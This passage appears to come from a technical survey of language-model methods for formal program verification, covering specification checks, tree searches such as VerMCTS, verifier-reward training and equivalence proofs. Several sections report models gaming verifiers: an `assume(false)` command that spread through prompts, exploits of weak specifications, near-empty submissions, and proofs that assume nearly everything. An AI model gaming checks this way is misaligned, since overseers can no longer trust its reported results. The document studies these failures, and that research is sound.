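The solver's result is exact, but it applies only to the two formulas. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. A separate language model compared the English versions with the original rules. It flagged about 16 percent of the rules that passed the solver's test and 29 percent of those that failed. That model also makes mistakes, so 16 percent is not an error rate. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using such formalisations in safety-critical work unless a qualified expert reviews them, even when they pass the round trip.

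That warning applies to results like those in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), where all 64 requirements in a haemodialysis benchmark passed a similar round-trip test. The translations may all have been right, but a requirement would also have passed if the model had misread it the same way twice.

Tests that the model didn't write avoid this problem. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) guarded against trivial specifications by running verified Dafny programs on test cases contributed by competitive programmers. Such tests can expose a misreading that the model repeats every time, but they cover only some inputs, and somebody has to know the right outputs.

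Dai and colleagues instead make it harder for a model to repeat its mistakes. For each task, they construct two small formal languages that can express the same specifications in differently structured formulas. The model writes specifications in both, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications still agreed 22 percent of the time, down from 25 percent. The method accepted specifications for just 30 percent of tasks, but a larger share of those specifications were correct. With the best of the three model settings, an average of 76 percent of the accepted specifications per task were correct, compared with 59 percent for the round trip.

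Disagreement between the two languages can also reveal that the request is unclear. One exercise asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but doesn't mention the case where the first word is empty. For that case, most of the model's specifications required "true" in one language and "false" in the other. A consistency check can't determine which answer the user wants, but a reviewer who sees the disagreement knows to ask about the empty word.

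## VerMCTS and other tree searches for verified programs

The repair loop and Clover both work on complete programs, but a verifier can often check the beginning of a program before the rest exists. Suppose a model defines a data type, then a function that uses it, then a lemma about the function. Dafny can check the function before the model starts on the lemma. This catches errors early and lets the model try many continuations of a correct opening, so writing the program becomes a search through a tree of partial programs.

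### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search divides a limited number of trials among many possible sequences of choices. In its best-known use, playing Go, each node of the tree is a position, and its children are the positions one move later. The full tree is too large to explore, so the search builds a small part of it, one node at a time. For each node *s*, it records the number of visits, *N*(*s*), and the total value of the results from those visits, *V*(*s*). Each round has four steps.

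Selection starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest score until it reaches a node without children. A common score is UCT, short for "upper confidence bound for trees":

```
score(s) = V(s) / N(s)  +  c · sqrt( ln N(parent) / N(s) )
```

The first term is the child's average result so far. The second is large for a child the search has rarely visited and shrinks with each visit. Their sum is an optimistic estimate of the child's value, and the constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches.

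Expansion adds a child to the selected node. Evaluation estimates the child's value, either by playing the game to the end or with a trained neural network. Finally, the search backs up the result by adding the value to *V* and one to *N* for the new node and every node above it. This changes the scores for the next round.

Neither form of evaluation suits programs well. Playing to the end would require a language model to finish the program each time, which takes many compute-intensive calls, and a neural network would need a lot of training data. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) uses the verifier instead.

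### What VerMCTS changes

In VerMCTS, a node is a prompt plus a partial program. The model extends the program one line at a time in Dafny, or one command at a time in Rocq, until the verifier can check it. The line `datatype Expr =` is unfinished, so it scores 0 and the model continues. Adding `Const(val: int)` completes a valid data type, which scores +1. The search adds an accepted extension to the tree as a new node. A rejected extension scores −1 and is not added, but the −1 still counts against the node it started from and every node above it.

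Dafny's verdict on a partial program gives an upper bound on the program's value, which is the best score any continuation can reach. A complete program scores +1 if it verifies and −1 if it does not. If Dafny rejects a finished function, no later code can correct it, so the partial program's value is −1 and the search can drop it. If Dafny accepts the function, the score of +1 is only an upper bound, because the rest of the program may still fail.

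One of the problems shows how an accepted function can lead nowhere. The model has to write an optimizer that removes every addition of zero from an arithmetic expression, and prove that none remain. Suppose it writes this:

```
function Optimize(e: Expr): Expr {
  match e
  case Add(Const(0), y) => Optimize(y)
  case Add(x, Const(0)) => Optimize(x)
  case Add(x, y) => Add(Optimize(x), Optimize(y))
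  case _ => e
}
```

Dafny accepts the function because it always terminates and returns an expression. But the function turns (0 + 0) + *x* into 0 + *x*, which still contains an addition of zero. The lemma is therefore false, so every proof attempt will fail.

The bound has two exceptions. Dafny lets a function call another that appears later in the file, so a partial program can fail just because a later definition hasn't been written yet. VerMCTS also gives −1 to an extension that reaches a length limit before Dafny can check it. In either case the search may miss a correct program, but it can't return an unverified one, because Dafny still has to accept the complete file.

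### When the search widens the tree

A Go position has a fixed list of legal moves, but a model can continue a program in endless ways. A search that allows each node only a few children can get stuck when all of them are bad, while one that always generates many wastes computation on easy steps.

VerMCTS therefore gives each node an extra "widen" child with a value of 0. When the search selects this child, the model writes a new alternative at that point in the program. To limit how often this happens, VerMCTS multiplies the second term of the score by a factor *p*, which is 1 for ordinary nodes and 0.1 for widen nodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues set *c* to 3.

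Take a node whose partial program ends just before the optimizer. It has one ordinary child, the faulty optimizer above, and a widen child. Dafny accepted the optimizer and then rejected 12 attempts to prove the lemma, so that child has 13 visits and a total value of 1 − 12 = −11. Suppose the widen child counts as having one visit, and the parent has as many visits as its children together. The next two rounds are:

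| Round | Child | Visits | Total value | Average | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty optimizer | 13 | −11 | −0.85 | 1.35 | **0.51** |
| 1 | Widen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Faulty optimizer | 14 | −12 | −0.86 | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Widen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | **0.49** |

In round 1 the search selects the faulty optimizer and the model tries the lemma again. Dafny rejects the attempt, which adds one visit and lowers the total by one. In round 2 the widen child has the higher score, so the model writes a different optimizer. If Dafny accepts it, the new node has one visit, an average of 1 and a score of about 6, and the next attempts at the lemma start from that node.

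With these settings, the search made 13 failed attempts at the lemma before it tried another optimizer. It would have done the same with a correct optimizer whose lemma was hard to prove.

### The 2024 experiment

Brandfonbrener and colleagues wrote nine problems for Dafny and also posed six of them in Rocq, making 15 in total. Each problem has several connected parts. For example, one problem asks for a binary search tree, a function that inserts a number, and proofs that the resulting tree contains the number and is still in order. They used Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, an open model with 34 billion parameters, without further training.

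The VerMCTS paper compares its method with three others. The first repeatedly generates whole programs. The second is a more conventional tree search that evaluates each node by having the model finish the program. The third is Reflexion, a form of repair loop.

A single run of a tree search generates far more text than writing a single program does, so comparing methods by number of attempts would be unfair. Brandfonbrener and colleagues introduced pass@T, the chance of success within *T* generated tokens (words or parts of words). They estimated it by running each method several times on a problem and taking the share of runs that succeeded within *T* tokens.

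VerMCTS raised the average pass@5000 by more than 30 percentage points over generating whole programs. In Dafny, its success rate was about four times as high. In Rocq, generating whole programs never succeeded within 5,000 tokens. The conventional tree search came second overall, and Reflexion came last. One Dafny problem and three of the Rocq problems remained unsolved by every method at that budget.

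Nine problems are too few to show how well the method works in general. Repeated runs make the result for each problem more certain, but nine other problems might have given a very different average. All nine are small functional programs, so none tests loop invariants, and one was also used to tune every method's settings. The experiment used a single model, and Reflexion's poor result suggests that this model was bad at using error messages, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that repair well. Pass@T also doesn't count the text a model reads or the time the verifier takes.

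The suite's own checks can miss a wrong specification. To check that the model proved the right property, a script added a hidden lemma stating that property and tried to derive it from the model's lemma. But the hidden lemma used the model's definitions, so in the optimizer problem a model could define "optimal" to be true of every expression and still pass. For one property of list reversal, the published hidden lemma is empty, so the script doesn't check that property.

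### AlphaVerus: a tree of repairs

VerMCTS uses each of the verifier's verdicts to guide its search, but not the error messages. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) combined tree search with repair. Each node is a complete Verus program with its errors, and each child is an attempted repair. They chose complete programs because fixing an error on one line often requires a change elsewhere.

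Branching helps because a repair can make a program worse. An ordinary repair loop keeps the new version anyway, so mistakes can accumulate. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) shows how much the starting point matters. In one test, a model tried to repair ten wrong proofs of the same theorem, with five runs of up to 32 rounds each. It usually repaired some of the proofs within a few rounds but rarely repaired others.

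AlphaVerus scores each program by how much of it verifies:

```
score = (verified functions − α · errors − β · warnings) / all functions
```

The constants α and β set the penalties for errors and warnings. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − α)/3. Higher-scoring programs receive more of the next round's repairs.

Llama 3.1 70B first generated 256 programs for each task. If none verified, the tree search made up to 256 repairs, 32 at each of eight levels. Aggarwal and colleagues gave ordinary repair the same budget, split into 32 separate chains of eight repairs. On 85 functions from HumanEval, the tree search brought the success rate to 32.9 percent and the chains to 29.4 percent, a difference of three functions. On 78 problems from MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the rates were 65.7 and 62.8 percent. A tree search that always repaired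 the highest-scoring program reached only 28.2 percent on HumanEval, less than the chains.

The best balance between new attempts and repairs is still unknown. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a method that doesn't score attempts. It chooses at random between starting again and repairing any earlier attempt, which keeps the tree's expected width and depth in balance as it grows. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that broad, shallow searches leave too little room for refinement, while very narrow ones take longer without proving noticeably more.

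### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Besides guiding the search for one program, a verifier's verdicts can improve a model's performance on later tasks. AlphaVerus did this without changing the model's parameters. It translated Dafny programs into Verus and included the successful translations as examples in later prompts.

Reusing earlier translations as examples also spread cheating. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed their filters in a test on 100 programs, one early translation contained `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept whatever follows. That translation became an example for later rounds, and soon the model was using the command in all its programs. One of the filters checks each new specification against a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and rejects the specification if Verus accepts the program.

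In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used the verifier's verdicts to train the model itself. *Re:Form* (2025) had earlier trained models in a similar way to write specifications for existing Dafny code. In Tan's first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs for each specification. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. Training made the model more likely to produce programs that scored above the average of the eight.

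The model learns nothing from a group of programs that all get the same score. If each program either passes or fails, and passes with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. When *p* is 2 percent, only about 15 percent of groups are useful.

The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but much of the gain came from poor specifications. In one task, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to screen out such tasks and trained on the rest. The reward then peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

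Tan next trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's errors after each failure. The reward for success fell by a quarter with each extra attempt. On held-out tasks, the share solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. The thesis summarises this as a rise from 9.7 percent, but that figure comes from the smaller model and includes partial credit for programs that only compiled.

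The larger model had mostly learned to write better first drafts. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successful runs needed only one attempt. In the training logs, the model often responded to an error by submitting an almost empty program.

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts still rewards it for exploiting any weak specifications that remain. Ma and colleagues therefore keep the specification fixed and audit the submitted file, and the audit result takes precedence over the verifier's verdict.

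### Breaking a proof into smaller ones

The second half of Tan's thesis leaves the model unchanged and searches for Lean proofs recursively. If a direct attempt fails, the model writes a proof sketch containing unproved intermediate claims. Each claim becomes a separate problem, which the model can solve directly or break down again. Lean then checks the reassembled proof. To verify a function that joins two arrays, for example, the system separately proved that the result has the right length, that its first part matches the first array, and that the rest matches the second.

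This kind of search can waste effort trying to prove false lemmas. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) uses a similar method, but first tests each proposed lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs. A counterexample rules out the lemma at once, much as a rejected function rules out a branch in VerMCTS.

Tan tested the method with GPT-5.3 Codex on 26 tasks that an initial run had failed to solve. Direct generation with up to five repairs solved 12 tasks, using 159 model calls and costing $18.85. The best recursive version solved 18, but it used 3,231 calls and cost $132.69, or about $19 for each additional solution. A much larger search can therefore solve more tasks, but these results don't show that recursion is a better use of the same budget.

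Recursion did worse than direct repair on a harder test. Tan took 30 proof tasks from a verification project for curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library written in Rust. Direct repair solved three, direct repair with tools for searching and inspecting proofs solved five, and recursion with tools solved two. The recursive system often used its budget on intermediate claims that brought it no closer to a proof.

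### Search and plain repair on equal budgets

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another MIT master's thesis, provides the best comparison between search and a strong agent, using 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. The plain agent keeps its whole history of attempts and errors, can search Lean's mathematical library, and can make up to 50 model calls per task. With GPT-5.4, it solved 60.3 percent of the tasks within 10 calls and 95.0 percent within 50. On the same tasks, GPT-5 had solved 22.5 percent in 2025 with a simpler loop and fewer attempts.

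On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 solved only 20 in its first 20 calls, then another 22 in the next ten. Yao suspected that the agent was staying with a poor approach for too long before changing course, which was a reason to expect search to help.

In Yao's first design, the nodes are partial proofs. A parent agent sends out several subagents, each with different advice and up to five calls. It reads their reports, may adopt one of their partial proofs as the new starting point, and sends out another group. With the same total limit of 50 calls, this design solved 67.8 percent. The subagents did not inherit earlier search results, so they spent most of their calls looking up lemmas and submitted only about one proof each.

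Yao then made each node a subagent's complete transcript, including its searches, attempts and errors. The parent could continue a transcript or start a new branch from it with different advice. This raised the result to 88.2 percent, still below the plain agent. Both used a similar number of tokens per task, averaging 55,000 for the search and 52,000 for the agent.

| Test | Model | Tree search | Plain repair |
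|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues, HumanEval | Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% | 29.4% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, MBPP | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.7% | 62.8% |
| Yao, all 423 tasks | GPT-5.4-mini | 54.8% | 57.0% |
| Yao, all 423 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| Yao, 62 large-number tasks | GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 87.1% |

With equal budgets, explicit search gave a weaker model a small advantage in 2024 but did not beat a strong agent in 2026. This is probably because a strong agent can remember what failed and change its approach without a separate program to manage the branches. But the two experiments also used different languages and search methods, so model strength may not explain the whole difference.

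Yao's result also makes the gain from Tan's recursion look small. Both experiments included Verina, where Tan's direct repair solved 117 of 187 tasks with an average of about five calls per task. Recursion then solved seven of 42 tasks that earlier runs had failed. Yao's agent solved 96.3 percent of the 189 Verina tasks simply by continuing for up to 50 calls, though with a newer model.

Other work on Lean also favours simple repair. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, report that an agent with repair, library search and a way to manage its notes competes with more complex systems at a fraction of their cost. They found repair consistently better than repeated fresh attempts. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes one problem from the Putnam mathematics competition that repair solved in five rounds, while ten independent attempts failed.

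Search may still help when a problem is hard and the token budget is small. On the large-number tasks, Yao's search was ahead of the plain agent until both had used about 120,000 tokens per task. The agent then overtook it, which Yao attributes to the parent's decisions interrupting long lines of work. Trying several approaches early and then letting the most promising one run uninterrupted might therefore work best, but Yao doesn't report testing that combination.

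## Proving that rewritten code behaves like the original

An equivalence proof uses the old program as the specification for its rewrite. The rewrite may be a translation into another language, an optimisation, or a refactoring such as splitting a long function into short ones. Using the old program as the specification makes sense if people have reason to trust it, for instance because they have reviewed it or run it for years.

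Running two programs on the same inputs gives some evidence that they behave the same way. Clover does this with five inputs, and the developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, do it on a much larger scale. But an equivalence proof has to cover every permitted input.

### Relational Hoare logic

Ordinary Hoare logic makes claims about one program. Relational Hoare logic, which Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, developed to prove compiler optimisations correct, makes claims about two programs at once:

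```
C ~ D : P => Q
```

P and Q are statements about a pair of states, one state for each program. The claim means that if programs C and D start in a pair of states that satisfies P, either both run forever or both finish in a pair that satisfies Q. Some versions of the logic drop the condition on termination, so a rewrite that never finished would count as equivalent to any program.

For example, suppose a loop adds 2*i to a sum on each pass. A rewrite avoids the multiplication by adding a running value `t` and then increasing `t` by 2:

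```
Original                     Rewrite
s := 0; i := 0               s := 0; i := 0; t := 0
while i < n:                 while i < n:
    s := s + 2*i                 s := s + t
                                 t := t + 2
    i := i + 1                   i := i + 1
```

Write s1 for the value of `s` in the original and s2 for its value in the rewrite, and likewise for the other variables. Both programs receive the same `n`. The proof needs a relation that holds every time the two loops test their conditions: the sums are equal, the counters are equal, and `t` is twice the counter. With ordinary whole numbers, the checks are:

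```
start:   0 = 0,  0 = 0,  0 = 2*0
test:    i1 = i2, n1 = n2            implies  i1 < n1 exactly when i2 < n2
pass:    s1 = s2, i1 = i2, t2 = 2*i2 implies  s1 + 2*i1 = s2 + t2
         i1 = i2                     implies  i1 + 1 = i2 + 1
         t2 = 2*i2                   implies  t2 + 2 = 2*(i2 + 1)
exit:    the relation                implies  s1 = s2
```

The "test" line shows that the loops make the same number of passes. The "pass" lines show that if the relation holds before a pass, it still holds after both programs complete it. By induction it holds when the loops stop, so the final sums are equal. For `n` = 4, `s` takes the values 0, 0, 2, 6 and 12 in both programs, while `t` takes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

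The proof relies only on how the variables of the two programs correspond. It doesn't use the fact that the result is *n*(*n* − 1), whereas an ordinary proof of the original would need that formula in its postcondition and *s* = *i*(*i* − 1) in its invariant. However, the proof would still succeed if the original were wrong and should have added `3*i`.

Such proofs get harder when the loops don't match step by step. If the rewrite counted down from *n* − 1 to 0, the two sums would usually differ until the end, and the proof would have to establish what each loop computes.

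### A correct verdict with a gap in the argument

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested whether language models can prove that rewritten code behaves like the original. One example comes from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel in a row, the original starts `x` and `y` at zero, applies a formula until the point escapes or the loop reaches its limit, and adds the number of passes to a total. The optimised version stores the squares of `x` and `y`, which lets it compute 2*xy* as (*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*².

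The two versions also reset `x` and `y` at different times. The original does it at the end of each pixel if another pixel follows. The optimised version does it at the start of each pixel after the first.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each whether the programs were equivalent. Both models correctly answered yes every time, but in one answer Opus claimed that `x` and `y` each have the same value in both programs at the top of the outer loop, which is false between pixels. In a run that Wang and colleagues reconstruct, the first pixel takes `x` from 0 to 1, 2 and then 5. The original resets `x` to 0 before returning to the top of the loop, while the optimised version still has `x` = 5. GPT-6.1 Sol did not make the false claim, but it never stated what does hold at that point, even though its induction depends on it.

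The correct relation has three cases. Before the first pixel, `x` and `y` are zero in both programs. Between pixels, they are zero in the original and can have any value in the optimised version. After the last pixel, they are equal in both. Opus found these cases when it had to write a formal proof. However, its first attempt assumed the relation between the outer loops, which contain about 80 percent of the code, without proving it.

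The programs in this example use whole numbers, but Mandelbrot programs normally use floating-point numbers. Floating-point rounding can make 2*xy* differ from the rewritten expression, so the same optimisation might change the picture slightly.

### Five models on 200 pairs

In Wang and colleagues' format, a proof is a list of steps. Each step gives a rule, the earlier claims it uses and a new claim about a pair of program fragments. A model may also include a claim without deriving it, as long as it marks the claim as an assumption.

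Two checkers examine the proof. One is specific to the programming language and tests each claim against that language's rules. The other is shared across languages and tests whether the claims fit together. For example, when one pair of fragments follows another, whatever holds after the earlier pair must imply what the later pair requires. The SMT solver cvc5 checks these implications and any remaining assumptions.

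The benchmark has 100 program pairs in each of two small invented languages. One replaces the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols. The other also inverts conditions, so that a loop runs while its condition is false. A typical pair has about 42 statements in total. Without feedback, the five models did as follows:

| Model | Correct verdict | Proof accepted | Code covered by assumptions in accepted proofs |
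|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.0% | 40.0% | 94.1% |

The verdicts are weak evidence of understanding, because all 200 pairs are equivalent and a model that always answered yes would score 100 percent. The proofs are more informative, but 170 of the 436 rejected proofs were in a form that the checker couldn't read, so not every rejection was a failure of reasoning.

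Feedback from the checkers raised the overall acceptance rate from 56.4 to 80 percent, and Opus's rate to 97.5 percent. The models repaired 303 of the 436 rejected proofs. But by the paper's counts, about 70 tasks whose first proof had passed ended without an accepted proof, probably because the workflow replaced assumptions with new sub-proofs before checking them. Keeping any proof that passed at either stage would have brought the overall rate to about 87 percent.

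Acceptance also doesn't show how much of a proof the model derived and how much it assumed. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both ended with accepted proofs on 146 tasks, but assumptions covered 6.6 percent of the code in Sol's proofs and 76.6 percent in Luna's. Sol derived everything in 93 of its proofs, and Luna did so in two. Qwen derived no statements in 50 of its 80 accepted first proofs.

Those proofs passed because cvc5 confirmed what the model had assumed. cvc5 had already confirmed every pair when Wang and colleagues built the benchmark, so a model could often succeed by assuming nearly everything. The solver's checks are also bounded, normally using 16-bit numbers and following each loop only up to a set number of passes, with that limit starting between 10 and 80. A proof that assumes its claims about loops is therefore closer to a bounded check than to the induction in the worked example.

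The models could not replace the solver. When they judged single claims from their proofs, they agreed with cvc5 98.8 percent of the time, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 had refuted. In one of GLM's false claims, one loop body computed `counter * factor` and the other computed `counter * 2`. The model's relation did not state that `factor` was 2, so it allowed states in which the results differed.

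### Translating loops into specialised languages

In the Mandelbrot pair, each loop had a counterpart in the other program. When code is translated into a language without loops, the proof has to relate two programs with quite different structures. *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) handled this with LLMLift, an early tool that used GPT-4 to translate code and help prove the translation correct.

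One of their examples is a Java loop that adds up the numbers below 100 in a list. The target is Spark, a system for processing data on many computers, which has the operations "map" (apply a function to every element) and "reduce" (combine all the elements). GPT-4 reads the Java code and writes a summary, which in simplified notation is:

```
reduce(map(numbers, x -> if x < 100 then x else 0), add)
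```

The summary replaces every number of 100 or more with zero and adds up the results. GPT-4 then writes a loop invariant, which states that the Java variable `sum` equals the same expression applied to the elements read so far. When the loop ends, every element has been read, so the Java result equals the summary. An SMT solver checks the argument, and fixed rules turn the summary into Spark code.

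LLMLift translated 44 of 45 Java programs into Spark, all 10 network programs into instructions for programmable switches, and all 83 programs in two sets of numerical code. An older tool that searched for translations without a language model succeeded on 40 of the 45 Java programs. It needed about 1,000 lines of code to describe where to search, and Bhatia and colleagues replaced those lines with a prompt in LLMLift.

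The method applies to functions whose only effect is to return a result. The proof covers the summary but not the final code, so a user has to trust the Python definitions of the target's operations and the fixed rules that produce the final code.

### Validating one translation at a time

A single proof covers every program CompCert compiles. A language model cannot have such a proof, because it doesn't translate by a fixed procedure that someone could verify in advance. Translation validation avoids the problem by checking each translation after it is produced.

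Compiler developers already use this method on LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages share. LLVM converts a program into an intermediate language and then optimises it. The tool Alive2 uses an SMT solver to compare a function before and after an optimisation.

The right claim to prove here is refinement, which means that the new program does only what the old one could have done. Strict equivalence is unsuitable because of undefined behaviour, where a language or its intermediate form prescribes no result for an operation. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true", even though on most processors the sum would wrap round to a negative number and make the test false. Under refinement, if the old program's behaviour is undefined on some input, the new program may do anything on that input. Where there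 is no undefined behaviour, refinement is the same as equivalence for programs like these that give one result per input.

Alive2 follows loops only up to a fixed number of passes, checks numbers of one fixed size at a time, and can time out on complicated arithmetic. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes these limits with a tool named Trivet. An ordinary program works out where undefined behaviour can occur and proves the routine cases. A language model then tries to prove the rest in Lean while also looking for a counterexample, and Lean checks whichever result comes first.

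Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid optimisations and 74 invalid ones. It proved all the valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the invalid ones, failing to resolve one that contained a loop. Many of the proofs cover numbers of every size, and those about loops cover any number of iterations, though only for a restricted class of loops. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid optimisations that had no loops and used numbers of fixed size.

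### From C to Rust

Developers often translate C programs to Rust because Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors. According to *Heimdall* (2026), most systems that use language models for this translation rely on tests to compare the two versions. *Heimdall* describes a tool that instead requires a symbolic check of equivalence before it accepts a translation. The tool works on eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Another tool, VERT, compares the C and Rust versions up to a fixed number of loop passes and nested calls.

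*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) removes the bound. C and Rust have no common formal definition, so the paper's tool, R2C2, compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate language and compares them there. An AI agent writes a refinement proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

A typical difficulty is that the two languages store the same data differently. In one example, a function copies a list of numbers, sorts the copy and looks for equal neighbours. The C version keeps the copy as a plain array on the stack, while the Rust version uses a `Vec`, a small record that points to an array elsewhere in memory. The proof relates the two by stating that both represent the same list, which serves the same purpose as `t` = 2*i in the worked example. It then shows that sorting preserves this relation and that the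 two loops compare the same pairs of neighbours.

Kim and colleagues had a language model translate the 519 C programs in VERT's benchmark. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct, found three that were wrong, and left 30 unsettled. For the three wrong translations, it produced counterexamples that neither VERT nor the symbolic testing tool RustAssure finds. On average, each program cost $2.91 and took 23 minutes. The programs are short, averaging 13 lines, but Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a small image-compression library that reads and writes files.

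The proofs depend on assumptions that a reviewer would need to check. For each program, Kim and colleagues decided by hand which inputs to allow, such as non-empty lists or positive numbers. A proof doesn't apply to any other input, even if the program receives it in practice. The team also had to trust its descriptions of 49 Rust library functions, and anyone who applies the result to the running program must trust the compilers too.

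Some of this difficulty disappears when the refactored code stays in Rust. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes automated equivalence proofs built on two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas. They translate a Rust program into a functional program, so for a large class of programs the proof doesn't have to deal with pointers.

### One definition of equivalence for a whole project

R2C2 builds its theorem from standard parts, so nobody has to write a new specification for each program. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applied the same idea to a larger body of connected material. It translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on program verification, from Rocq to Lean, but did not translate the textbook's proofs.

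The tool rocq-dove reads each Rocq statement and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. An AI agent writes the Lean version, and another tool imports it back into Rocq. The agent then proves in Rocq that the original and the imported copy are equivalent.

Two data types can count as equivalent if values can be converted from one to the other and back without loss. For theorems, Theorem Labs also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Without that requirement, all true statements would be equivalent, and "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". A mistake in this definition of equivalence could have made all 1,276 proofs worthless, but a reviewer has to check the definition only once.

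The agents completed 1,237 statements, or 97 percent, without help. The other 39 depended on six very hard ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Agents failed completely when they tried to translate more than nine connected statements at once, so for each new statement, the project gave them finished translations of everything it depended on.

The proofs take about 215,000 lines to cover 6,000 lines of Rocq and 25,000 lines of Lean. Theorem Labs estimates that the work would have taken people 2.75 years and calls this a 350-fold saving. That figure doesn't include the work of building rocq-dove. Textbook statements are also cleaner than most commercial code.

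### Full proofs and bounded checks

Papers on all these methods use words such as "verified" and "equivalent", but the checks differ in how many runs of a program they cover:

| Work | What it compares | Result | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | General-purpose code and specialised languages | 137 of 138 translated | All inputs, for functions without side effects |
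| Liao and colleagues | LLVM code before and after optimisation | 147 of 148 settled | All inputs and any number of passes |
| Alive2, in the same study | The same, without loops | 20 of 30 proved | Numbers of one fixed size |
| Kim and colleagues | C and Rust | 486 of 519 proved, 3 refuted | All inputs that the team allowed |
| Theorem Labs | Rocq and Lean | All 1,276, six with human help | The whole of each statement |
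| Wang and colleagues | Pairs in two invented languages | 80% accepted with feedback | Mostly 16-bit numbers; a limited number of passes for assumed loops |

A bounded check takes less work than a proof and can still find many errors, but if it follows a loop for 80 passes, it can miss a fault on pass 81. For a pure rewrite, an unbounded proof can replace the part of a review that looks for differences between the old and new results. A bounded check is closer to very thorough testing. Either way, a reviewer still has to examine the definition of equivalence and the list of permitted inputs.

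### What equivalence leaves out

A provably equivalent program keeps the original's faults. A team that wants to fix a fault during the rewrite therefore has to exclude the affected inputs from the equivalence claim and specify the new behaviour separately.

Another way round this is to prove the old program correct as well. Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum contains fast routines that are hard to verify and slower ones that are easier to verify. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove that a slower routine gives the right results and that the fast one is equivalent to it. Together, the two proofs show that the fast routine is correct. This again requires a specification, but the difficult proof about what the code computes is needed only for the simpler routine.

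Undefined behaviour is an exception to the rule that faults carry over. Refinement lets the new program do anything on inputs where the old one's behaviour was undefined. In the C function that looks for equal neighbours, copying a very large array can exceed the stack, and the proof doesn't constrain what the Rust version does with such an array. A team may be moving to Rust because of inputs like these. Rust can prevent memory corruption on them, but the refinement proof doesn't show that the answer is right.

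A rewrite can also introduce undefined behaviour. Suppose someone writes the worked example in C, with a 64-bit sum and signed 32-bit variables for everything else, and runs it with `n` = 2³⁰. The largest value of `2*i` in the original is 2³¹ − 2, which just fits in 32 bits. The rewrite increases `t` to 2³¹ at the end of the last pass, which does not fit. The program never uses that value, but the overflow is still undefined in C. The earlier proof does not cover this case because it is about integers of unlimited size.

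Two programs can also return the same results but take different amounts of time. Mazzucato and colleagues describe two programs that compare a secret key with some data byte by byte. One stops at the first difference, while the other always reads to the end. They are functionally equivalent, but an attacker who measures how long the first program runs can find where the first difference is and work out the key one byte at a time. For a 16-byte key, this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ without the timing information.

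Relational Hoare logic can express the missing requirement, that running time doesn't depend on secrets, but this needs a separate proof. That proof compares two runs of the same program with different secrets, rather than two programs. Memory use also needs its own proof. R2C2 compares the returned value and the data that the function's arguments point to, so a translation that used ten times as much memory could still pass. A proof of equivalence doesn't show that an optimisation made a program faster, so developers have to measure its speed.

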